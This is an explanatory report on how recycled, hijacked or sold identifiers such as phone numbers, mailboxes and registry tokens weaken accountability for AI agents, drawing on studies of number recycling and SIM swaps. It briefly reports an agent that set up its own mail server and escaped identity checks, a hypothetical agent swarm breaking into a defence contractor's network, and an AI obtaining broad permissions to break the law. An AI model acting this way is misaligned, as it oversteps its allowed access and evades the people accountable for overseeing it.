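# Recycled and transferable identifiers in AI agent accountability

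## What an identifier does for accountability, and how it changes hands

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, like sending messages, making payments or calling other services. People who deal with an agent usually know it by an identifier, such as a phone number, an email address, a domain name or an entry in a registry. If the agent overcharges a customer or leaks a file, the identifier is often the only lead to who is responsible. But most of these identifiers can pass to someone else. Phone companies give abandoned numbers to new customers, strangers register lapsed domain names, thieves take over accounts, and owners sell their identifiers. Trust and blame tend to stay with the number or name even after its holder changes.

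Phone subscribers and website owners had this problem long before AI agents did. Agents now have it because companies have begun to give them the same kinds of identifiers that people use. On 28 September 2026 the startup Manus released Cue, an app that gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, according to Constantin's *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (2026). Cue's agents can send messages, take the user's calls and spend money within a budget. Five days earlier, the communications company Bird had opened its email, messaging and voice services to agents. Bird says agents can also get a phone plan through its network, according to Move the Needle's *Bird.com opens its communications network to AI agents* (2026).

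### Who acts, for whom, and how anyone can tell

An invented company makes the terms easier to follow. Tarn Parts sells spare parts for farm machinery, and an AI agent does its invoicing. The agent sends bills, chases late ones and tells customers which account to pay into. It has four identifiers:

- a phone number from an ordinary phone company, from which it texts reminders;
- a mailbox at a public mail provider, which Tarn opened before it had a website;
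- Tarn's domain name, where the website also carries an agent description file, a short machine-readable file that sets out what the agent does, how to reach it and which key checks its signatures;
- a token in a public registry of agents, meaning a digital entry that its owner can sell, with past customers' ratings attached.

Tarn is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for it. A relying party is whoever accepts an identifier or credential and acts on it. This could be a clerk at a customer's office who reads an invoice and pays it, or the customer's purchasing agent.

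Neither the machine an AI agent runs on nor the address it writes from reliably identifies it. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Communication Networks*, one agent may run on several devices, move between them, hand parts of a task to other agents, and act for different principals under different authority. When something goes wrong, the source address on a message therefore doesn't establish which agent acted, on whose behalf, or with what permission.

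An identifier is a name, number or address by which others recognise an agent or its principal. The US standards agency NIST defines the term more strictly in its *Glossary* for digital identity, where an identifier belongs to a single entity within a given context and is "never assigned to any other entity" in that context. A recycled phone number does not meet that definition, but people use phone numbers as identifiers anyway. Much of the trouble comes from relying parties who assume that such identifiers are never reassigned.

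A credential, such as a key, a certificate or a signed token, proves the right to use an identifier or to act. One definition of *credential* in NIST's online glossary of security terms is "Evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". Tarn can safely print its phone number, an identifier, on every invoice, but it must guard its mailbox password, a credential. An identifier can also serve as a credential. When a website texts a login code to a phone number and lets in whoever types it back, anyone who acquires the number also acquires the proof needed to log in.

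A binding is a recorded, checkable link between an identifier, a key and a principal. The key is normally one of a pair. The holder signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Tarn's binding might be a registry record stating that a certain phone number and public key have belonged to Tarn Parts since a certain day.

With these pieces in place, an investigator can trace an action to an identifier, and then use the binding to find the principal. Without the binding, the investigator can get no further than the identifier. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (September 2026) published a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous instance of the AI model Claude. The sender said that its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, that it had set up its own mail server, and that no identity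 check had stopped it in twenty hours. If the account is true, Schneier has a working email address but does not know who is responsible for it, and the address does not prove that an agent wrote the message.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the missing step "thin" identity, which ties every action an AI takes to some human principal. They compare it to know-your-customer rules for banks. In their opening story, a swarm of agents sent to speed up a home internet connection breaks into a defence contractor's network. One of the agents gave a name and a build number that no company will acknowledge, and others had shut down months before the FBI called. *How to Count AIs* also argues for a "thick" identity, which would distinguish one AI agent from another so that the law could act on agents directly. That is a more ambitious project, and it isn't needed to work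 out who should refund a Tarn customer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats persistent agent IDs as a foundational control. It recommends that IDs distinguish individual running instances, because two copies of the same agent can act differently, and that each ID be linked to a principal.

An identifier can support accountability even if the public cannot see which person or organisation it is linked to. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), vendors of identity systems have settled on "no anonymous agents" as a baseline and bind each agent to a verified person or organisation. The paper argues that accountability and identifiability can be separated, citing China's national agent-identity layer, which splits knowledge of the binding between parties. A relying party does not need the principal's name as long as someone can recover it when there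 is a reason to.

### What agents are given, and who can give it to someone else

The most useful thing to know when choosing an identifier scheme is who can give an identifier to another holder.

| Identifier | Who can reassign it | How it usually comes free |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The phone company | The customer cancels or stops paying for good |
| Mailbox at a public provider | The provider, if its policy allows reuse | Disuse or deletion |
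| Mailbox on the principal's own domain | The principal's administrator, and anyone who later gets the domain | The agent retires, or the domain lapses |
| Domain name | The registry, which lets the next applicant register a lapsed name | The holder fails to renew |
| Agent description file | Whoever controls the domain or server that hosts it | The domain or server changes hands |
| Name in an agent registry | The registry's operator, under its own rules | Expiry or removal |
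| Registry token | In the usual design nobody but its holder, who can sell it | Sale |
| Cloud or platform account | The platform and the customer's administrators | Deletion |
| Key | Nobody, since no issuer can take it back | Never; it can only leak or go out of use |

Phone numbers have the most explicit rules. US phone companies must hold a number back for at least 45 days after a customer gives it up for good, and must release it within 90 days if the customer was a household or 365 if it was a business, according to *Reminder of 45-Day Minimum Aging Period for Numbers* (2022) from NANPA, which administers the North American numbering plan. If an agent platform supplies the number, the phone company's customer may be the platform, and the principal only a customer of the platform. Tarn would do well to find out who the phone company's customer is before printing the number on anything.

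AI agents from different companies have no shared way to prove who owns them or who answers for them. DNSid is one attempt to fix this using existing domain names. It would give each agent a lasting identity tied to a domain name and backed by cryptographic proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that the project comes from a division of Identity Digital, a company that runs domain registries, and that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, has joined its advisory council. But holders rent domain names for a term, so an identity tied to one lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying, unless the scheme adds a safeguard of its own.

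Platform accounts can be tied much more tightly to a single agent. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a preview product, describes agents that can have a user account with its own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. The account has no password, and its link to the parent agent instance is immutable, so nobody can move it to a different agent. Deleting the parent also deletes the account. Human sponsors can switch an agent on or off but cannot edit its settings. The email address is a less reliable identifier, because an administrator can generally reuse it for a new account once the old one is gone, and people outside the company see the address but not the permanent ID behind it.

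Nobody can reassign a signing key, but anyone who copies it can use it alongside the rightful holder, and the signatures won't show which of them signed.

### Reassignment, hijack and transfer

Control of an identifier changes by one of three routes, and what separates them is how control moved, whatever the new holder's motives.

In a reassignment, the issuer gives an abandoned identifier to a new holder. The phone industry calls this recycling. If Tarn drops its number, the phone company waits out the required period and then gives the number to a stranger who buys a phone. Most people who receive a recycled number want nothing from its past, but some do. Even a fraudster who registers Tarn's lapsed domain on purpose acquires it by reassignment, because Tarn had let it go.

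In a hijack, someone takes control of an identifier that its holder is still using. A thief may persuade the phone company to move Tarn's number to the thief's SIM card (a SIM swap), steal the mailbox password, or copy the key.

In a transfer, the holder knowingly passes the identifier to another party. For example, Tarn might sell its whole business, including the domain and agent, to a respectable competitor. Or it might sell only the registry token, with its five years of good ratings, to a stranger.

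How an identifier changes hands affects who knows about the change and could warn others. After a reassignment, the issuer has a record, and the old holder at least knows that it stopped paying. Both sides know about a transfer, though the seller may not want to publicize it. During a hijack, the thief may be the only one who knows until something breaks. In all of these cases, relying parties do not know unless somebody tells them or they check.

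A holding period is one holder's unbroken period of control over an identifier. Residual trust is trust that an earlier holder earned and that still attaches to the identifier. The exposure window is the time between a change of control and the moment relying parties stop honouring the old trust. Suppose Tarn gives up its phone number on 1 March, the phone company reassigns it on 1 May, and a customer who has the number saved as "Tarn invoices" deletes the entry on 20 June. That customer's exposure window is the 50 days from 1 May, since nobody could misuse the number while it was idle.

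### A number, a date and a list of holders

Suppose that on 10 May a text from Tarn's old number asks customers to pay into a new account. "This number sent it" sounds like an accusation against Tarn, whose name is on the customers' phones. But Tarn held the number only until 1 March, nobody held it in March and April, and the stranger has held it since 1 May. To tell who "this number" refers to, an investigator needs to know when the text was sent and who held the number at that time. The date of the complaint is not a substitute. If a customer complains in June about a rude text sent in February, an investigator who looks up only the present holder will identify the stranger instead of Tarn.

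The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, set up a database for callers who fear that a number has passed to somebody else. Under the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019), phone companies report each month when customers permanently gave up their numbers. A caller submits a number and a date on which it was reasonably sure of reaching the right person. The database returns "yes", "no" or "no data" on whether the number has been disconnected since that date. According to FCC launch material, every query must contain both a telephone number and a date of consent.

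The database is of limited use for accountability. It stores the date of a number's latest disconnection but, to protect privacy, nothing about subscribers, so it can show that the holder changed but not who either holder was. Identifying them requires the phone companies' own records. Callers must also agree to use the database only to make lawful calls or send lawful texts, which does not cover a customer who wants to vet an incoming text. The FCC counts a number as disconnected only when the subscriber gives it up for good or the provider permanently withdraws it. Moving a number to another phone company does not count, because the same customer keeps it. The database would therefore record a reassignment, but not a SIM swap or the sale of a business with its phone line still running.

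The activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, have a similar gap. They show an agent's request as coming from an application or a user, without marking it as an agent's. Microsoft advises administrators to join these logs with sign-in records, which hold the information needed to tell whether an identifier belongs to an agent. A fuller remedy would be to record each identifier's successive holders in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but that nobody can secretly change or cut.

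### What goes wrong when the holder changes

Four kinds of failure follow from a change of control.

The new holder can inherit authority. The stranger with Tarn's old number asks the mail provider to reset the invoicing agent's password, and the provider texts a code to the number it has on file. With that code, the stranger can read the agent's mail and send invoices from its real address. The stranger doesn't need to deceive any person, because the provider's system treats control of the number as proof of being Tarn.

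The new holder of an identifier can inherit its reputation. Whoever buys Tarn's registry token gets no access to Tarn's systems and doesn't need it, because customers see a seller with years of satisfied buyers and pay in advance. Better passwords don't protect against this residual trust, since every login is legitimate.

Blame can fall on the wrong holder of an identifier. Tarn gets the angry calls about the text of 10 May, or the stranger gets a debt collector's letter over a bill that Tarn's agent mishandled in February. Granting permission inside an organisation can also misplace blame, even if no identifier leaves the organisation. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, in which a digital certificate marks every act as the company's. They concede that an AI with its own goals could obtain broad permissions by mistake and break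 the law, and the company would be blamed.

Finally, the rightful holder can be locked out. A thief who takes over Tarn's mailbox changes the recovery number first, and Tarn then cannot read its customers' replies or warn them from the one address they trust. A company that forgets to renew its domain is also locked out, losing the website, the description file and any mailbox on that domain at once.

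Lockout alone is an expensive nuisance, but when it follows inherited authority, the intruder keeps working and the victim, the only party with a reason to stop it, no longer has the means to.

### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus asks

The closest thing to an agreed international position on agent identity comes from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published its results in July as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including "traceable identity". Under this principle, each agent should have its own identifier, which others can check, and its credentials should be "positively scoped, time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent". On these terms, the credential held by Tarn's invoicing agent would permit only the actions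 it lists and would expire, and the agent could not pass it to another agent.

Identifiers and credentials of this sort are meant to let a counterparty verify whom it is dealing with, let an investigator attribute an action to an agent or deployment afterwards, and let someone step in when a system malfunctions or causes harm. The companion report divides the work among several parties. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials and design delegation so that an agent carries proof of who authorised it and for what. Deployers manage the credentials over their lifetime and attest the agent again when it or its underlying model changes. Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted runtime environment so that a stolen credential does not work elsewhere, as Google Cloud already does for agents on one of its services.

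Of the three routes, the principle is strongest on hijack, because a thief gains little by copying a credential that expires soon and works on only one platform. It is much weaker on reassignment and transfer. The words "by the agent" apply only to the agent, so the principal is free to sell, and Tarn could sell its registry token without breaching anything. The principle requires identifiers to be unique but, unlike NIST's definition, does not require that an issuer never give the same one to somebody else later. A recycled phone number would meet the requirement because it is unique on any given day. Bengio and colleagues do ask organisations for a clear policy on whether an agent's credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when the agent outlives the user session that authorised it, but they do not say which of the three it should be.

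Two recommendations about how long an agent's identity should last appear to conflict, but they are compatible if identifiers are kept separate from credentials. Bengio and colleagues note that systems now create, clone and destroy agents so quickly that persistent credentials become infeasible, and that such agents need short-lived authentication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for persistent IDs down to the individual instance. If Tarn's agent runs as forty copies on invoicing day, every copy's credential can expire by evening, while each copy's identifier stays in the log and never goes to another copy.

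## Checking a phone number: recycling and SIM swaps

There are too few phone numbers for each one to stay with the same holder permanently, though an agent's log entry can keep its identifier forever.

### Why a dropped number comes back

American phone numbers have ten digits, and adding an eleventh would be very expensive because many automated systems can only handle ten. The FCC therefore gives phone companies (carriers) numbers in blocks of 1,000, and its rules push them to reuse abandoned numbers before opening a new block. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) cites FCC figures of about 35 million disconnections a year, against more than 860 million numbers in use at the end of 2018. That is roughly one number in 25.

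Most numbers become available for reassignment because the holder cancels, picks a different number or stops paying. Google Voice and Twilio, a company that rents phone numbers to software developers, can also reclaim a number that goes unused. An agent that sends texts only at harvest time could lose its number this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

After the waiting period of at least 45 days, the carrier puts the number back on its list, and a new customer gets it with a new line or picks it on the carrier's website. Nobody tells the banks, shops and friends who still have the number saved under the old holder's name. The list turns over quickly. Lee and Narayanan logged 2,449 available Verizon numbers in September 2020 and found only 330 still available a month later.

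People who give up a phone number can easily misjudge how soon it will be reassigned. The researchers phoned customer service 13 times at each of two carriers and asked when an old number would go to someone else. T-Mobile's staff gave seven different answers, from one hour to one year. Verizon's staff gave eight, from one week to four months. The most common answer at both was 30 days, which is shorter than the legal minimum of 45 days. After the researchers reported this, both carriers added the 45-day minimum to their support pages.

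### What was still attached to 259 numbers

Lee and Narayanan studied what a stranger would gain by taking over a recycled number. In August and September 2020 they opened prepaid accounts at Verizon and T-Mobile and used the carriers' web forms to see which numbers were available. They left out AT&T, which had no such form. They kept only the blocks in which the available numbers were scattered instead of nearly consecutive, a sign that earlier customers had used the block. That left 159 numbers at Verizon and 1,438 at T-Mobile, and they drew a random sample of 100 from the T-Mobile numbers.

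The researchers looked up each of the 259 numbers on two people-search services, which sell personal details about people who have been connected with a number. They also entered each number on the account-recovery pages of Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo, whose replies showed whether an account still used it. They did not try to get into anyone's account. Where a people-search service listed an email address for the number, they checked whether that address had appeared in a known password leak.

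| Finding | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account at one or more of the six sites | 171 of 259 | 66% | 60–72% |
| An account at one or more of the six sites, and an email address from a password leak | 100 of 259 | 39% | 33–45% |
| An account at Amazon, AOL, PayPal or Yahoo | 100 of 259 | 39% | 33–45% |

The bottom row matters because these four sites let users rely on texted codes both to reset a forgotten password and to pass the second login check. With those settings, whoever holds the number can take over the account without anything else. Lee and Narayanan did not know which settings each account holder had chosen. But Yahoo and AOL offered no safer option at the time, so Lee and Narayanan could conclude that the accounts linked to 68 numbers, 26% of the sample, were definitely open to takeover.

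The people-search services also returned a hit for 171 numbers, but not the same 171. The two checks together flagged 215 different numbers, so both checks flagged 127 of them.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions. If the phone numbers were independent random draws, about 95 of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The real uncertainty is larger. The share of numbers with a linked account was 79% at T-Mobile and 58% at Verizon, so the overall 66% partly reflects how many numbers the researchers took from each carrier. Verizon's 159 numbers also came from just 32 blocks, and numbers in the same block may have similar histories.

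The researchers also chose blocks that looked recycled, so the 66% rate doesn't apply to every number on a carrier's list. They used the people-search results to estimate how many of Verizon's available numbers had had an earlier holder. In the scattered blocks, which they took to be entirely recycled, 60% of the numbers produced a hit. Across all of Verizon's available numbers, weighting each kind of block by its size, the rate was about 34%. If never-used numbers produce no hits and recycled ones produce hits 60% of the time in every kind of block, then the recycled share is 34 divided by 60, or about 56%. The researchers estimated that Verizon had 1.8 million available numbers, which means about one million were recycled, with an interval of 420,000 to 1.6 million.

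For someone choosing identifiers for agents, the study has two larger limits. It measured the opportunity for misuse, but not how often anyone takes it. It also covered only numbers that two mobile carriers were offering to consumers in 2020, while many agents will get an internet-telephony number from a company like Twilio. Such a number may have been used only to send delivery notices and have no personal accounts attached, or a series of short-lived software projects may have used it to sign up for dozens of services. The study doesn't show which is more common. It also didn't separate out business numbers, which carriers may hold back for up to a year, giving more of the old links time to lapse.

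### One week each with 200 old numbers

A person who gets a recycled number by chance doesn't go looking for linked accounts, so Lee and Narayanan also tested what calls and messages arrive unprompted. Between November 2020 and January 2021 they ran 20 prepaid lines, ten at each carrier, and changed the number on every line weekly for ten weeks, for a total of 200 recycled numbers.

The phones received 1,491 calls and texts from 1,064 senders. To protect the earlier holders, the researchers recorded only the time, the sender's number and whether each was a call or a text. They inferred the type of message from the sender, with help from a robocall-blocking company. Nineteen of the 200 numbers (9.5%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 14%) received sensitive calls or texts meant for someone else. Fourteen got calls or texts likely to reveal personal details, from senders such as pharmacies, hospitals,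 schools and banks. Six, including one of those fourteen, got messages from services that send login codes, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft.

The 9.5% rate could be too high or too low for recycled numbers in general. The researchers picked only numbers that still had a linked account at one of the six sites, which pushes the rate up. But the test lasted only a week, and someone who keeps a number for a year will see far more than it could catch. The test also didn't count texts from relatives or colleagues, because the researchers couldn't identify them from the sender's number. In an earlier survey that Lee and Narayanan cite, 72 of 195 people reported bad experiences with recycled numbers, such as getting messages meant for the previous holder.

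The six numbers that received login codes are the most worrying result for an agent scheme. Each code showed the new holder that an account existed, which service it was with, and that the service would accept a text as proof of identity. The earlier holder may have been unable to log in.

### Fifty calls to customer service

In a SIM swap, a thief takes over a number that its holder is still using. Carriers routinely move a number to a new SIM card when a customer loses a phone or buys a new one, so the thief only has to impersonate the customer. The real customer's phone then loses service.

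Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how well five American carriers guarded against fraudulent SIM swaps. They opened ten prepaid accounts at each carrier, used every account for at least a week, then had research assistants phone customer service and ask to move the number to a new SIM. The assistants played a weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number and could not fake caller ID or argue with a manager. If they couldn't answer a security question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer.

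| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No successful check at all |
| US Mobile | 3 | No successful check at all |

At the three big carriers, staff asked about the account's recent activity, which an outsider could find out or even cause. At the two smaller companies, the attacker couldn't answer any of the questions, but staff sometimes moved the number anyway. Their systems evidently let an employee do this without recording a passed check. Some staff also helped unintentionally. One AT&T representative let the caller guess at a date and said whether each guess was getting closer.

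Callers generally needed to answer only one question correctly, even after failing several others. All four carriers that used PINs asked for the PIN first, which is a sound check, but a caller who failed it got an easier question. In any identifier scheme, a strong proof adds little if the issuer will accept a weak one instead. A scheme with good keys has the same problem if its procedure for recovering lost keys is poor.

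In all, 39 of the 50 swaps succeeded. This 78% rate comes from staged calls about prepaid accounts at five carriers the researchers chose, and nobody knows how many real attempts fail. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's acting chair, overstated the result when the agency began work on new rules in 2021, saying the study had found that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed, according to the Lee and colleagues project page. The results by carrier are more useful, but they also rest on small numbers, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. Lee and colleagues also tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three big carriers and found hints of stronger checks, though they call those results anecdotal. But they deliberately made their attacker weak, so a determined criminal in 2019 would probably have done better.

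They then examined which accounts a thief could open with a swapped number. They were able to sign up at 145 websites from a public list of sites that text login codes, and they worked through the login and recovery pages. At 83 sites, a thief with both the phone number and the password could get into an account that used the default or recommended settings. At 17, about 12%, some settings let a thief in with the number alone, and 13 of those 17 made such settings the default or recommended them. Lee and Narayanan later found the same flaw when they studied recycled numbers. A texted code could reset the password, and another texted code passed the login check meant to protect against a stolen password. The researchers warned all 17 companies in January 2020, and nine left the flaw in place.

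On 9 January 2024, an intruder used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to announce falsely that the agency had approved funds holding bitcoin. The SEC said the intruder had taken over the phone number tied to the account through a SIM swap at the carrier, then reset the password. In July 2023, staff had asked X to turn off the account's second login check because they were having trouble logging in, and nobody had turned it back on. The SEC said it had no evidence that the intruder had entered its own systems.

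### What carriers must do now

For over a decade, FCC rules had barred carriers from accepting easily found personal details as proof of identity from a caller who wanted call records. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules aimed at SIM swaps and at port-out fraud, in which the thief moves the number to a different carrier. The new rules cite the Princeton research more than 50 times, according to Lee and colleagues.

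Under the new rules, when anyone requests a SIM change or a move to another carrier, the carrier must use secure methods to check who is asking and notify the customer immediately. Staff who take customers' calls may not see account data until the caller has passed the check, which would have stopped the guessing at AT&T. Carriers must also train staff to spot this fraud and give customers a clear way to report it. According to the National Law Review, they must keep records of SIM change requests, and of the checks they made, for at least three years. Those records would be the best evidence if Tarn Parts, the spare-parts company whose agent sends its invoices, had to prove that somebody else controlled its number on a certain afternoon. But the carrier holds them, and a Tarn Parts customer who received a fraudulent text can't simply look them up.

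The FCC's order took effect on 8 January 2024, except for ten subsections that the FCC delayed indefinitely because they require companies to collect information and the White House budget office had to review them first. Carriers were supposed to comply with the remaining fraud measures by 8 July 2024. American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024) reports that in June trade associations asked the FCC to move every deadline to March 2025 or until after the review, and that the responsible bureau granted part of the request. The ten delayed subsections bind carriers only from the date the FCC announces for them in the Federal Register. Anyone whose scheme depends on these protections should find that notice and ask the carrier what it checks today.

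In 2026 the FCC proposed that prepaid carriers and other voice companies collect and keep customers' personal information, which privacy advocates oppose, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Proposal to End Anonymous Prepaid Phones Sparks Privacy Backlash* (2026). Both Princeton studies were easy to run because they used prepaid accounts, which anyone could open without a credit check. If the proposal took effect, carriers could more often identify who held a recycled number on a given day. But some people have good reason to want an anonymous phone. Lee and Narayanan note that survivors of domestic abuse change their numbers to escape their abusers, who may then acquire the old numbers.

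In November 2026 the FCC also adopted rules requiring internet-telephony providers to get new national-security certifications before they can draw US numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. These are the companies most likely to supply agents with numbers. The certifications should keep some bad suppliers out, but they don't govern how a legitimate supplier reassigns a number from one customer's agent to another's.

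### Are SIM swaps becoming rarer?

Successful SIM swaps have probably become less common, at least at one carrier. T-Mobile reports that successful swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (November 2026). It credits identity checks and two settings, SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection. These protections are a real change from September 2019, when prepaid customers who called to ask for extra protection found that none of the five carriers had any to offer.

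The figure comes from T-Mobile itself, though, and covers only that company. It is a percentage with no counts, so it doesn't show how many swaps still get through. T-Mobile also says that attempted intrusions, which it measures separately, rose 37% over a recent 12-month period.

Carriers are moving away from texted codes. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon are joining a service that lets a website check a phone number directly with the carrier, as Telecompaper's *Aduna progresses phone number-based user security with major US mobile carriers* reports. Other services tell a website whether a number has recently changed hands. Neither kind of service helps a customer who relies on a number saved in their contacts, because the customer never checks it with the carrier.

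Measures against SIM swaps don't prevent recycling. A carrier could stop every SIM swap, and the rules would still allow it to give Tarn's old number to a stranger on the 46th day.

### What a new holder could do with the invoicing agent's number

Neither Princeton study tested a number that an AI agent had used, so applying the findings to Tarn is an inference. The mechanisms should carry over because websites and customers treat an agent's number like anyone else's, but the percentages may differ.

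The new holder would receive the replies to Tarn's payment reminders, and some replies would contain account details, complaints or reasons for not paying. About one in ten of the numbers in the Princeton study received something sensitive within a week. Tarn's agent texts every customer who is late, so the new holder would probably hear from one of them in less than a week.

The new holder could also give approvals that are meant to come from Tarn. Suppose Tarn's bank texts a code to confirm each new payee. The number alone isn't enough to start a payment, but a thief who already had the bank password could use it to get past this check. The customers' own checks are a bigger worry. A careful customer who gets an email with new bank details might text the saved number to ask whether the change is real. If the person who sent the email also has Tarn's old number, they can reply that it is.

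Finally, the new holder could reset passwords, starting with the one for Tarn's mailbox. In the recycling study, 139 of the 259 numbers (54%) were linked to an account at Google, Yahoo or AOL, which all run public email services. Whoever controls the mailbox can request reset links from any service that sends them there. For Tarn, that could include the company that manages its domain name and the platform that runs the agent, where an intruder could change the agent's instructions.

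A hijack would be worse for Tarn than a reassignment in one respect, because Tarn would still be using the number. The bank would be texting current codes to it, and customers would be in the middle of conversations. A person whose phone loses service usually notices within hours, but nobody carries an agent's phone. The agent might record that its texts had failed and try again the next day. If Tarn rents the number through an agent platform, the carrier's warning about a SIM change may go to the platform. Tarn should find out where those warnings go and make sure a person reads them.

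If Tarn gives the agent a new number, that number may also have belonged to someone else. Lee and Narayanan estimated that a Verizon prepaid customer who chose a block of numbers at random in 2020 would get a recycled number about 42% of the time. That is probably too low, because they counted every number in the consecutive-looking blocks as new, and a third of the ones they checked in those blocks produced a people-search hit. With a recycled number, Tarn's agent might find that a service it needs already has an account under that number. It might also receive messages meant for the previous holder, and could act on them if it treats every incoming text as a reply to an invoice.

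Lee and Narayanan mainly advise people who are giving up a number to park it, which means moving it to a service that holds it for a small monthly fee. The line must still be active, so Tarn would have to do this before cancelling. While the number is parked, Tarn can remove it from the mailbox, the bank and every other account, and tell customers to delete it. Parking has no set end date, but once Tarn stops paying, the number goes back to the carrier that first issued it. Customers who never deleted "Tarn invoices" will still have it in their phones.

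## Checking an email address: expired mailboxes and single sign-on

Phone companies reissue numbers because they have a limited supply. Email providers can create as many addresses as they like, but some still reissue old ones because the short, memorable names were taken first.

A stranger can often do more with an old mailbox than with an old phone number. Li, Chen and colleagues examined the password-recovery pages of 239 of the world's most visited websites in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*. At 89% of them, access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password. They put the share where an intruder would get into the account lower, at 81%, because some sites also ask for a username or block logins that look unusual.

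### How a mailbox address comes free

A mailbox at a public provider closes when its holder deletes it or goes too long without signing in. On a company's own domain, the administrator deletes mailboxes, and if the domain lapses, all its addresses become available at once. Providers differ on whether someone else can take the address of a closed mailbox.

| Mailbox | After deletion | Can someone else get the address? |
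|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Google erases the mail after 30 days | No |
| Outlook.com, Hotmail, Live, MSN | The holder can reopen the account for 30 or 60 days | No, if the account closed after June 2019 |
| Yahoo | The holder can return for 30 days in most countries, up to 180 in some | Yes |
| Company mailbox on Microsoft 365 (2021) | The administrator can restore it for 30 days | Yes |
| Company mailbox on Google, Zoho or Amazon (2021) | No waiting period | Yes, at once |

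Google tells users that nobody can use a removed Gmail address in future, and a holder who switches to a new Gmail address keeps the old one as an alternate. In 2013, Microsoft reissued addresses after 360 days without use, according to T3's *Microsoft begins recycling old inactive Outlook email accounts*. It stopped doing so on 1 July 2019, according to a Microsoft support reply.

If a provider never reissues an address, its former owner may be unable to receive login codes for other accounts. In *Is it possible to recover an Outlook account that I manually closed*, E58 (2026) reports closing an Outlook mailbox in 2022 and later finding that Google was still sending it login codes for a Gmail account. A Microsoft moderator replied that nobody, including E58, could recreate the address. An administrator who deletes an agent's recovery mailbox could have the same problem.

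Yahoo still lets other people claim old usernames. It empties a mailbox after a year without use, and the holder can get the username back only if nobody else has taken it, according to Cord Cutters News' *Yahoo is Deleting Old Accounts. Act Now To Save Your Account*.

Company mailboxes are the most likely to matter for agents, and they have the loosest rules on reusing addresses. *An Investigation of Identity-Account Inconsistency in Single Sign-On* (Liu, Gao and Wang, 2021) checked four business email services and found that none of them warns an administrator that an address has had an earlier holder. All four charge per user per month, even for mailboxes the administrator has switched off, which gives administrators a reason to delete unused mailboxes.

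### What happened when Yahoo recycled names

Yahoo announced in June 2013 that it would release usernames unused for over a year. It promoted the change by saying a customer could be albert instead of albert9330399, as Cisco noted at the time. Yahoo promised to wait 30 days before reissuing a username and to notify shops, banks and social networks. It said that only 7% of the usernames had a mailbox, according to Ask Bob Rankin's *What Happens to Inactive Email Accounts?*.

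Cisco doubted that this would work, because bounced mail helps only if the sender reads the bounce, and it was unclear which companies Yahoo should notify or how they would know a notice was genuine. Cisco also pointed out that when anti-spam researchers turn expired domains into spam traps, they first reject all mail for months so that honest senders will give up, but those senders often keep sending mail.

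The new holders soon began receiving their predecessors' receipts, flight confirmations and court documents, Techlicious reported. One of them, quoted in Mailjet's *8 lessons learned from Yahoo’s bold move of recycling inactive email addresses*, had learned the last four digits of the earlier holder's social security number and where their child went to school. He said he could have opened their Facebook account. Yahoo planned a "Not My Email" button and said only a "very small number of users" had reported such mail. But few people complain to their provider about getting a stranger's mail, so the low count is weak evidence that the problem was rare.

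### An old reference to a new mailbox

Long before Yahoo made this kind of mistake, programmers called it a use-after-free bug. A program that needs memory gets a block of it and keeps a pointer, which records where the block is. When the program has finished with the block, it gives it back, and the system can reuse it. If the program later follows a leftover copy of the pointer, it reads whatever is there now. An attacker who can choose the new contents may be able to take over the program.

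Gruss, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Use-After-FreeMail* that the same failure can occur wherever holders have stored an identifier that leads to a resource. For email, the resource is the mailbox, the identifier is the address, and the holders are every website, customer and friend with the address on file. The danger arises when someone can swap the resource without the holders noticing.

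A system can keep old copies of an identifier from leading to a new resource in two ways. It can never reassign the identifier, or it can find and cancel every stored copy. The second method works in software, where tools can track the pointers. It fails for email because copies of an address are in strangers' databases and people's memories. Gruss and colleagues therefore recommend above all that providers never release an old address.

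They also discuss an existing internet standard, RFC 7293, that resembles the FCC's database of disconnected phone numbers. The sender adds the date it last knew who held the mailbox, and the receiving server returns the message if the holder has changed since. They found no mail server using it.

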